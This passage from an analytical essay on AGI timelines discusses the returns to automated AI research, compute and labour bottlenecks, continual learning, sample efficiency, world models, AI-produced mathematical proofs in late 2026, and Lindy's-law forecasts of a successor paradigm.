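| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 12 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third | 24 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 48 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| Fifth | 96 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |

When r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times the effort of the last but has only twice the labour, so each takes longer. When r is 2, each needs only 1.4 times the effort of the last, so the doublings speed up. The formula then gives infinitely many doublings within 21 months, but in reality progress would slow as software approached the limit of what a fixed number of chips can do. Nobody knows how far away that limit is.

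In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past data that the feedback from AI systems improving AI software could overcome diminishing returns. This depends on r, a measure of the returns to software research, which would have to be above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also treats r as crucial to how AI develops. But estimates of r have wide ranges that include values both below and above 1. Researchers have to measure effort by proxies such as published papers or one laboratory's staff, which miss ideas that come from elsewhere.

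Efficiency is just as hard to measure. Suppose cumulative research effort has doubled every year. Then r is about 1.6 if recipes improved 3× a year, about 3.3 if they improved 10× a year, and about 0.4 if they improved 30% a year, which is Steven Byrnes's estimate for core algorithms alone. So which column of the table applies also depends on how fast recipes have improved, which is disputed.

METR's result doesn't settle the value of r. People still do essential parts of the work at Anthropic, so the fully automated loop in the table isn't running yet. A one-time benefit from good coding assistants could double the pace for a while even if r were below 1.

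### Compute for experiments

The most common objection to runaway progress is that thinking can't replace experiments. If a hundred times as many researchers share the same chips, most of them will be waiting. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this with a formula that economists use for inputs that partly replace each other. With equal weights on experiment compute E and labour L, it reads

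pace = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can do. In that case, if E stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero, which leaves a maximum pace of (½)^(1/ρ). The maximum is 32 with ρ = −0.2, in line with Forethought's figure of about 30, but falls to 2 with ρ = −1.

With a 30-fold ceiling on the speedup, progress could still be fast, since a year's worth of software improvement would take 12 days. A twofold ceiling would end the acceleration almost at once. METR's central estimates, excluding the part METR credits to other causes, suggest that AI has already made Anthropic's recipe improvement about twice as fast. Either the bottleneck is weaker than ρ = −1 implies or those estimates are too high.

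Nobody has a good direct estimate of ρ for AI research, but the historical growth of compute and labour offers an argument against a tight bottleneck. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while research labour has grown by only three or four. If the two inputs could barely replace each other, most of the extra compute should have been useless for lack of people to use it.

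Better recipes may also ease the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If a recipe halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level. But scale-dependent improvements may need tests that use about a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and a more efficient recipe doesn't reduce that share, so the laboratory can't run more of these tests. For these improvements, the loop is harder to sustain under Cotra's formula. With experiment compute fixed, doubling the labour multiplies total research effort by only 1.4, and r must exceed 2 rather than 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

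### Large runs and work that cannot be divided

Large training runs take time that extra labour cannot eliminate. Suppose a laboratory spends nine months developing a recipe and three months training with it. If AI makes development ten times as fast, the full cycle shrinks from 12 months to 3.9, a speedup of only about three times.

Laboratories can partly avoid this by improving a base model they already have, as Moonshot did with K2.5, or by choosing shorter runs. Many post-training changes don't need a new base model, but a new architecture or pre-training optimizer usually has to wait for the next one.

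Some human work has the same effect. If a tenth of a project has to happen at the old speed, the whole project can't go more than ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. An employee could be truly 12 times as productive only if the tasks AI doesn't speed up used to take at most 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. Reviewing code, choosing between research directions and agreeing on how to use the chips could easily take longer than that.

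This limit eases as models improve. Once people can trust a model to review another model's code, review no longer slows the project. A faster model can also speed up steps that must be done in order, which hiring more people can't do. So the limit depends mostly on whether models acquire the judgment they still lack.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is the most encouraging evidence for people who expect the loop to continue, but METR isn't confident in it. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the details. Progress could also continue over that period without accelerating further.

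### Half a year in 2027

METR's range implies very different values for half a year of recipe changes in 2027. The table assumes that recipes improved 3× a year before the acceleration, that the index tracks the logarithm of effective compute and that compute still grows 5× a year:

| Overall pace compared with the earlier period | Recipe gain in six months |
|---|---|
| 1× | 1.7× |
| 1.3× | 2.6× |
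| 2× | 6.7× |
| 3× | 26× |

At 1.3×, six months in 2027 would bring somewhat more progress than six months in 2025, and at 2× they would bring as much as a full year did in 2025. A figure between the two seems the safest expectation for Anthropic, given the 1.4× from all developers' models and the other reasons to think that the index is inflated. There is less evidence for other developers.

Just maintaining the faster pace of research will take more and more help from AI. New ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to compensate, so next year's models must speed up research by more than this year's did. If they can't, the pace will gradually slow again.

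AI help will probably change some parts of the training recipe faster than others. It is most useful where experiments need little compute and an automatic check can score the results, so data mixtures, training tasks and reinforcement learning settings could change several times in six months. The basic architecture may change no more often than it did in 2025, because the rate of change depends on how often a developer trains a new base model.

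Anthropic is also deliberately slowing part of the loop. It moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can verify the delay. The 14-day wait should slow research only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Dario Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished its three unreleased models roughly six weeks apart, so with a wait that long, a newer model would usually be ready before researchers could start using the last one.

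## What present methods may lack

Faster research leads to AGI only if some recipe within reach can produce it. Sceptics think present methods lack things that tuning won't add, mainly lasting learning, learning from few examples, an understanding of the physical world, and original ideas.

### What the AAAI survey asked

Many researchers had similar doubts in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, and 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025).

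"Current AI approaches" could cover game-playing programs, robotics and systems built on explicit logic as well as LLMs. "Scaling up" suggests adding no new ideas, so the result bears mostly on whether an unchanged recipe would reach AGI with more compute. Someone who expected LLMs to get there after a few years of refinement could still have answered "unlikely".

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* changes the survey's question to whether neural networks alone will be enough for human-level intelligence. Answering no to that version would also rule out most refinements of current methods. On a survey question closer to that version, 61.8% of those who answered thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. That view looks less plausible now, at least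 for mathematics. Today's reasoning models can run programs and use proof checkers, but as far as anyone outside the laboratories knows, they are still mostly neural networks.

The 76% is probably a share of only some of the 475 respondents, because they chose which themes to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. If 55% answered the AGI questions, the 76% would be about 200 people. Two thirds of all respondents worked mainly in academia, and about a fifth were students. Reasoning models were at most six months old at the time of the survey. The survey is good evidence that many researchers doubted plain scaling at that time, but it doesn't include their reasons, which matter more.

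### Learning that lasts

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release, so a model that fails at a task uses the same parameters when it tries again. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's o1 and o3, left the company to work on this problem, which he considers a barrier to AGI. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says of current models, "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly."

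Developers could keep training a model after release, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks over 35 years ago and still see it in LLMs. A network spreads each piece of knowledge over many parameters that also hold other knowledge, so changing them to learn something new disturbs the rest. The brain seems to avoid this by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

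Fixed parameters also have advantages. Malicious users could teach bad behaviour to a model that learned from every conversation, and safety tests done before its release might no longer apply.

If the lack of lasting learning matters, AI agents should gain less from experience than people do, and so far they have. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* points out that agents together accumulate research experience much faster than any person. Yet no agent has learned to do research from start to finish as well as capable people do after years of practice.

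Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed argument that this is hard to fix, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026). His example of real continual learning is AlphaZero, a program that began with random moves and became an expert by playing against itself, each improvement building on earlier ones. Byrnes thinks an LLM can learn to imitate a person at one moment, but not the way that person changes over years. Human learning changes the brain's connections, whereas a trained LLM would have to reproduce the effects of those changes with fixed parameters. He concludes that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to run them.

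Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which an LLM is trained on data with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A transformer builds one idea on another from layer to layer, and Byrnes thinks it would run out of layers.

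One reader replied that the model can also write notes. In a model with 93 layers, such as Kimi K3, each token allows 93 steps in sequence, so 1,000 tokens allow 93,000. However, results from the top layers can reach the bottom ones only through the token the model writes. If the vocabulary has 130,000 entries, one token carries at most about 17 bits. The reader thinks this may be enough, because reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its early layers can use. Byrnes answers that such notes are only a longer textbook, which the model has to make sense of from scratch at every token.

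Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote. It would be worth running because the two sides expect different results, but a small model might fail only because it is too small. His other evidence is indirect. For example, he says models are more likely to fail in unusual private codebases whose complexities appear nowhere on the internet. He says explicitly that his argument doesn't show that LLMs can't scale to superintelligence.

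Most jobs don't require reinventing linear algebra, so cruder kinds of memory may still help a lot. Coding agents already keep files of lessons for later sessions. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, as models get better at using it. Models still make mistakes with it; Kimi K2.5, for instance, tends to treat notes at the start of its context as important even when they are irrelevant. Notes also work better for facts than for skills. Byrnes argues that no system of notes could replace the 20 years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert.

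Frequent retraining is another substitute for continual learning. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, made an influential case for the importance of continual learning in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A reader replied that a large group of agents could learn quickly even if each one learns slowly. The agents would identify the skills they lacked, build environments to practise them, and train the next version of the model. If a model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person, a skill that takes a person 100 hours would take the model 100,000 hours, but 10,000 copies could accumulate that much practice in ten hours. The reader admits that this can't work for everything, such as learning to win a war, because nobody can fight 1,000 different wars for practice.

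Researchers are also looking for better ways to update the parameters themselves. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a matrix of parameters W and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 8, B and A have 65,536 entries between them, or 0.4% as many as W. Finding good values normally takes a round of fine-tuning. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and produces the correction immediately. The model can then use the contents without keeping the document in its context. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. He has a point, because storing a document is much easier than building up a new field of knowledge.

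Google has experimented with the architecture instead. Its Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own parameters when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. In Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, some layers change quickly and others slowly. A test model called HOPE forgot less than standard transformers, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Google didn't test whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the work wasn't a breakthrough.

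No method yet works well for every kind of change. Rewriting the prompt adapts a model quickly to each new subject but makes it worse at later ones. Distillation adds knowledge steadily but does poorly at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during use handles changed facts best but is sensitive to noisy rewards.

Some researchers still think a solution to continual learning is close. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that the path to AGI may be shorter than people expect if methods for updating parameters can be scaled up. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is optimistic about continual learning but not about LLMs, which he says represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from continual backprop, which keeps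 resetting a few of a network's least useful units so that the network can keep learning. He co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

The lack of lasting learning is a strong reason to doubt that today's training recipe would reach AGI unchanged, at least by definitions that require memory, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. It is a weaker reason to doubt that refining the recipe would get there, because most of the proposed fixes still rely on gradient descent, which training already uses to adjust parameters in small steps. Byrnes himself expects that somebody will eventually write an algorithm capable of lasting learning.

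### Learning from few examples

Lasting memory isn't much help if every lesson takes thousands of repetitions. Patel illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for every small part of their job. Laboratories prepare slides differently, and the tasks themselves vary.

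LLMs train on far more language than a person learns from. A person who hears 15,000 words a day hears about 100 million by the age of 18. DeepSeek trained V4 on 33 trillion tokens, which at three quarters of a word per token is about 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times as many. Reading 50 books a year from the age of eight would add perhaps 40 million words to the person's total, which would still leave V4 with about 180,000 times as many.

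This ratio exaggerates how much worse models are at learning. V4 has absorbed far more facts than any 18-year-old, in far more subjects and languages. Children also learn from what they see and touch, and evolution has shaped their brains. Developers often train on more text than they need to because it lets a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, reach the same level of ability.

Driving gives a similar ratio. In Florida, learner drivers have to log 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. According to Transformer, Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, as well as billions in simulation. Even without the simulated miles, that is over 130,000 times the learner's total. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because learners have spent years watching traffic before they start, and Waymo's cars kept adding miles long after they could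 drive.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that models' failure to keep learning is a major bottleneck. He calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". His view supports looking for new ideas, but not necessarily abandoning neural networks or large training runs.

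Patel also treats the laboratories' spending as evidence. They pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial spreadsheet, which he thinks would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job. I don't think this follows, because a company that expected such models in two years would still want to sell one that can use spreadsheets today. Teaching a common skill once is also more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but says that people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. This part of his argument is stronger, because a single company may not produce enough examples to make up for slow learning.

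A possible answer is that models can learn how to learn within their context. Pre-training on varied text gave them a broad understanding of the world, and practice in enough different environments might teach them to work out unfamiliar situations in general. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026 is some evidence for this, though developers may have trained on similar puzzles.

It is unclear how fast the gap in sample efficiency is closing. Compute-equivalent gains don't measure it, because a recipe can save compute while using more data. Poor sample efficiency seems to matter most for jobs where examples are scarce. It makes automating those jobs with a frozen recipe expensive, and refining the recipe will help only if that reduces the number of examples a model needs or makes new examples cheap to produce.

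### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks that the training objective itself is part of the problem. A video model that tries to predict every pixel has to deal with details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a more abstract description of what comes next. An encoder f turns the present scene x and the next scene y into vectors. A predictor g then tries to get from the first vector to the second, given an action a. In simplified form, training reduces

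error = ‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖².

The encoder can discard the leaves and keep mostly what matters for the prediction. Training also has to stop it from discarding everything, since an encoder that gave every scene the same vector could have zero error. With a good predictor, a robot could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

LeCun's best evidence is V-JEPA 2, which Meta built while he was there. A robot using it moved unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, aims to extend the approach beyond short, specific tasks. He hopes these models could eventually also represent abstract causes and effects, such as what happens when a company enters a new market.

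The AAAI report gives a related reason to doubt learning from text and video. An agent that only watches usually learns which things occur together, while one that acts can test what causes what. But the report also says that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about causes, and that there is no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied agents that match people. It suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks".

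Robots improved considerably in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. General-purpose language models can control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

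The second result is harder to reconcile with the idea that language models can't represent the physical world, because Astra could hardly have controlled a body without some usable information about space and movement. But it also failed 39 times, and the test was only a simulation. The Mercedes result is much closer to useful work, although a 96% success rate still means one failure in every 25 attempts, and a production line is far more predictable than a home.

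Patel's point about robotics therefore still stands. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so he thinks the hardware is good enough for much useful work. But the robots can't learn as quickly as their operators do, so companies have to collect examples from a thousand different homes to teach them to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

LeCun's argument bears most directly on whether AGI needs a different way of learning, because he wants to replace the objective that every LLM is trained on. If AGI doesn't have to do manual work, LeCun has to show that the lack of a world model also holds back work at a computer. Some advocates of world models think this lack explains why LLMs are unreliable on long tasks. But the length of software tasks that models can complete has grown from minutes to about a work week without a replacement for the training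 objective, which counts against the strongest version of that claim.

World models could also supplement LLMs rather than replace them. Google DeepMind said in early 2025 that it planned to build very large generative models that simulate the world. A lab could use such a simulator to produce practice tasks for an LLM, or connect the two directly. Most people would probably call the result a refinement of present methods.

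### Original ideas

Another common claim, that LLMs only recombine what they have read, became harder to defend between October and December 2026, when AI systems solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In March of that year, Byrnes had written that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs hadn't come up with useful new conceptual frames.

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof, which OpenAI published with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only the year before. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Anthropic and OpenAI also released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an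 algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes about these proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

The day after those proofs, OpenAI released another, which shows that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes at least about n^2.25 operations, and can be done in about that many. Decades of work had lowered the known upper limit to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré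 claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026).

These proofs are recombinations in the same weak sense as every human proof, since each is a sequence of logical steps that follow rules mathematicians already knew. If the claim is that models can't get beyond what experts have been able to work out from the same literature, it is false. Matrix multiplication is an especially clear case, because repeating the prevailing opinion would have given the wrong answer.

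A narrower version of the claim still holds. People had already posed all these problems, some of them decades earlier, and judged them important. Mathematics also advances when someone invents a concept that makes new questions possible, as Arthur Cayley did with matrices in the 1800s. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that it contains such a concept. Mathematicians will find that out by trying to use the proof's methods on other problems. Outside researchers have already re-proved OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices, so people can understand at least some of the work.

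These results are also weaker evidence about fields where nobody can check an answer quickly. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts. With 50,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, which a checker can pick out. If the model instead produced 50,000 business strategies or theories of history, someone would have to read them all, and the best one might not be recognisable for years. This difference also affects training, which may be why models that can solve famous problems in mathematics did badly on METR's tests of judgment.

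Checking may not explain all the success in mathematics. The local smoothing proof was formalized in Lean the day after the model found it, so formal checking may have played little part in the search. All these proofs must have taken some skill at judging which approaches were promising, since no computer could try every possible sequence of steps. It is unclear how well that judgment carries over to subjects where training provides less reliable feedback.

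The proofs remove what was one of the best reasons to forecast that AGI will need a different way of learning. They don't show that a fixed training recipe is enough to reach AGI, because laboratories changed their recipes many times before getting these results.

### The case that present methods are enough

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, thinks the breakthroughs needed for AGI have already been made, a view reflected in the title of his interview with Sequoia Capital. People who share this view usually don't deny that today's models have the weaknesses above. They expect ordinary work on the training recipe to fix them, or think models can do most of what matters despite them.

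Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that researchers find hard to leave alone. He thinks further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. In his view, a model with a long enough context and good enough notes wouldn't have to learn the way people do, just as a plane doesn't have to flap its wings. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was less difficult than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026, though people may disagree about what counts as satisfying.

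This view has some historical support. Understanding language, learning from a few examples in a prompt, and reasoning at length all once looked like barriers, and larger models or new training stages overcame them. Patel grants this, but says that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3 could automate half of all knowledge work, and it couldn't. He therefore expects that when laboratories make progress on continual learning, people will discover that something else is missing. Both views fit the record, because the methods have overcome one obstacle after another and nobody has been good at predicting how many were left.

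Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that LLMs could transform the world even if they never learned continually. This is plausible, but a system could transform the world and still fall short of most definitions of AGI.

The strongest argument against the sceptics is that present methods could lead to AGI without reaching it themselves, by speeding up the search for whatever is missing. One of Byrnes's critics suggests that automating AI research may not require very deep continual learning, because the field already has well-developed concepts and plenty of easy improvements left to find. Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's basic ability to learn will discover how to build that ability, after people have failed for most of a century.

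Patel's objection is strongest against the idea that AI systems will work out how to achieve continual learning alone, but they could also help by making human researchers faster. Suppose human-level continual learning is ten years away at the old pace of research, the upper end of Patel's estimate of five to ten years. If AI tripled that pace, it would take a little over three years. METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies a speed-up of about that size for training recipes in general, but continual learning might benefit less because it is hard to test quickly whether a model has learned something that will still be useful months later.

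## What a changing recipe means for AGI forecasts

Someone can doubt that today's recipe will ever produce AGI and still expect AGI soon, because developers will change the recipe. Arguments about timelines often confuse what today's recipe could do if it had more compute with what developers will have built by a given date.

### Trends that already include new recipes

Many forecasters plot the abilities of past models and extend the line. Each point on the line is a model trained with one of the best recipes of its day, so the slope already includes the benefit of new recipes. Extending the line assumes that developers will keep finding new recipes at about the same rate.

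A forecast for a fixed recipe has to exclude the gains from better recipes. Suppose a trend line reaches some milestone in three years, while compute grows 5× a year and recipes improve 3× a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute provides ln 5 / ln 15, or about 59%, of the progress, so the milestone would take about five years with a frozen recipe. If recipes instead improve 10× a year, compute provides only 41% of the progress, and freezing the recipe would stretch the three years to more than seven.

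The real delay could be shorter or longer than this. Some past improvements help more as compute grows, so a frozen recipe would keep gaining from them. But the gains from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks eventually level off, so a frozen recipe might never reach the milestone.

A trend can also include a change that won't be repeated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to past data and compared how well each predicted data not used in the fit. Two separate straight lines predicted best on three of four measures of ability, and reasoning models seem to explain why progress sped up. Extending the old slope of Epoch's index from April 2024 would have made a forecast for October 2026 about 18 points too low, more than a year of progress at the new pace. A forecaster who extends the new slope today assumes that gains as large as those from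 reasoning will keep coming.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons now grow about 10× a year, compared with about 3× before 2024. It predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute, but its median forecast for AGI is still only three years away. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when METR's harder tasks still showed growth of about 10× a year.

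A forecast also depends on which tasks it starts from. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, horizons on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to check are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, they are a third to half as long as on METR's. Two forecasters who start from these two kinds of task therefore begin with horizons that differ by a factor of 40 to 60, even if they agree about future progress. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress.

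### Doubt about the recipe and the date of AGI

A simple sum shows how doubt about today's recipe fits with a near date. The numbers are invented. Say there is a 20% chance that today's recipe, with more compute, is enough to reach AGI by some date. If it isn't, say there is a 25% chance that somebody finds what is missing and puts it to use in time. The total is

20% + 80% × 25% = 40%.

This forecaster thinks today's recipe will probably fail but still gives AGI a 40% chance by that date. Lowering the recipe's chance to 5%, with the other estimate unchanged, still leaves a total of 29%. To get a low total, a sceptic has to argue that the missing part is also unlikely to arrive soon. With a 5% chance for the recipe and a 10% chance for the missing part, the total is about 15%. Surveys in which researchers doubt that scaling will be enough, such as the AAAI's, are evidence only about the recipe's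 chance.

Dwarkesh Patel is one example. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says he has spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He still expects superintelligence by 2030. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, his reason is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics models are best at, where great persistence uncovers many easy gains. In late 2025 he doubted that such systems could find the missing abilities themselves, so he seems to have become much more optimistic about the second number.

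### Scott Alexander's estimate for a new approach

In 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposed a way to estimate that second number. He grants for the sake of argument that LLMs can't become AGI and asks how long a new approach as revolutionary as the transformer would take to arrive. He answers using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

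The rule follows from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the approach's reign. If the approach has lasted T years and will last L in total, the fraction T/L is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A successor arrives within t more years if L is at most T + t, which means that T/L is at least T/(T + t). The chance of that is

1 − T/(T + t) = t/(t + T).

The transformer dates from 2017, so T is 9. The chance of a successor is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should see a 25% chance of that paradigm being developed in the next three to five years, about as soon as many believers in LLMs expect AGI.

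The answer depends heavily on the starting date. The table applies the rule to landmarks on Alexander's own list:

| Approach and starting year | Years so far | Chance of a successor within three years | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 5% | 2085 |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 2042 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 2035 |
| Chatbots trained on human preferences, 2022 | 4 | 43% | 2030 |
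| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 2028 |

"Successor" means something different in each row. Replacing deep learning would change almost everything about how developers make models, while the next step after reasoning models might be one more training stage. So choosing a row means deciding how much has to change before AGI, which people already disagree about.

The rule also assumes that people are asking about the end of the transformer's dominance at a random moment, which is doubtful because they are asking while transformers are improving very quickly. The rule can also fail badly. In 1976, when multi-layer networks were nine years old, it would have given the same 25% chance of a successor within three years, but the next landmark on the list came 34 years later. The rule gave a wait at least that long a 21% chance, so this case doesn't refute it, but it does show how little information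 about a field the rule uses.

Alexander answers two objections. The first is that new ideas get harder to find. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which he thinks usually keeps the time between advances about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon do research too, so he expects the successor sooner than the rule predicts. The second objection is that a new idea takes time to scale up. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says developers spent most of that time building up compute they now have.

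His argument has a larger gap, because the next paradigm might not be enough for AGI either. Suppose it has a 50% chance of being enough and takes a year to scale up. A three-year window then leaves two years for the discovery, so the 25% falls to 2/11 × 50%, or about 9%. This lowers the total chance of AGI in the invented example from 40% to 27%, which is a substantial reduction but not nearly enough to put AGI in the distant future.

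Alexander also expects a new paradigm to change the trend very little. He says labs won't risk pursuing alternatives as long as LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stall, he expects labs to spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, and progress to resume where it stopped.

Steven Byrnes expects a much more abrupt change. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from a fairly uniform learning algorithm in the brain's cortex, and that AI researchers haven't yet found an equivalent. A small group that few people are watching could find it while experimenting with toy models. He guesses a human-level system might then need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training. In that case, forecasters would get no warning from the capability trend, and the new approach wouldn't start from where LLMs stopped.

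Critics reply that technologies with huge profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier, with a few exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. One reader of Byrnes's essay partly supported him, arguing that training with about as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, cost only about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 five years later, so many small groups could afford to try. The reader still thought that such reasons, leaving LLMs aside, shouldn't raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%. Under Alexander's rule, the chance that a successor to the transformer appears in that time is 53%, although a successor isn't necessarily AGI.

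Byrnes's scenario seems less likely than Alexander's, because laboratories now search hard for ways to save compute and copy each other within months. But extending a trend can't rule it out, since its main claim is that it wouldn't be visible in the trend beforehand.

### Predictions that can turn out false

If every improvement counts as part of "current methods", the claim that current methods will reach AGI can't fail. The remedy is to fix the criteria before anyone knows the result. For example, somebody could predict in December 2026 that a system will meet all of these by the end of 2030:

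- A named panel agrees that it matches top human experts on a published set of cognitive tasks.
- It is a neural network trained by gradient descent.
- It started as a model pre-trained mainly to predict the next token.
- It passes without any component trained separately on a different objective, except through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The prediction would be false if no system passed the panel's test in time, or if the winning system depended on a separately trained world model of the kind Yann LeCun wants. A transformer whose memory learned by gradient descent on the same objective would count in the prediction's favour. Other boundaries would also be reasonable, as long as they were fixed in advance.

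The third criterion doesn't require most of the training compute to go to next-token prediction, because that rule might exclude models that people now call LLMs. At some laboratories, reinforcement learning has already begun to use more compute than pre-training. A prediction about a frozen recipe would need stricter terms that specify a published recipe, such as Kimi K3's, and the rules for scaling it up.

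Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make an existing forecast testable in a similar way. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says the prediction should have been more precise and come with intermediate predictions. It then defines the milestone precisely enough to check whether the forecast comes true, and describes the progress needed up to 2027 for the forecast to be on track. It also argues that the forecast will probably fail.

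*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checks the AI 2027 scenario's intermediate predictions for 2025. Both co-wrote the scenario, which predicted a score of 85% on a benchmark of software repairs by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later data raised this to about 75%.

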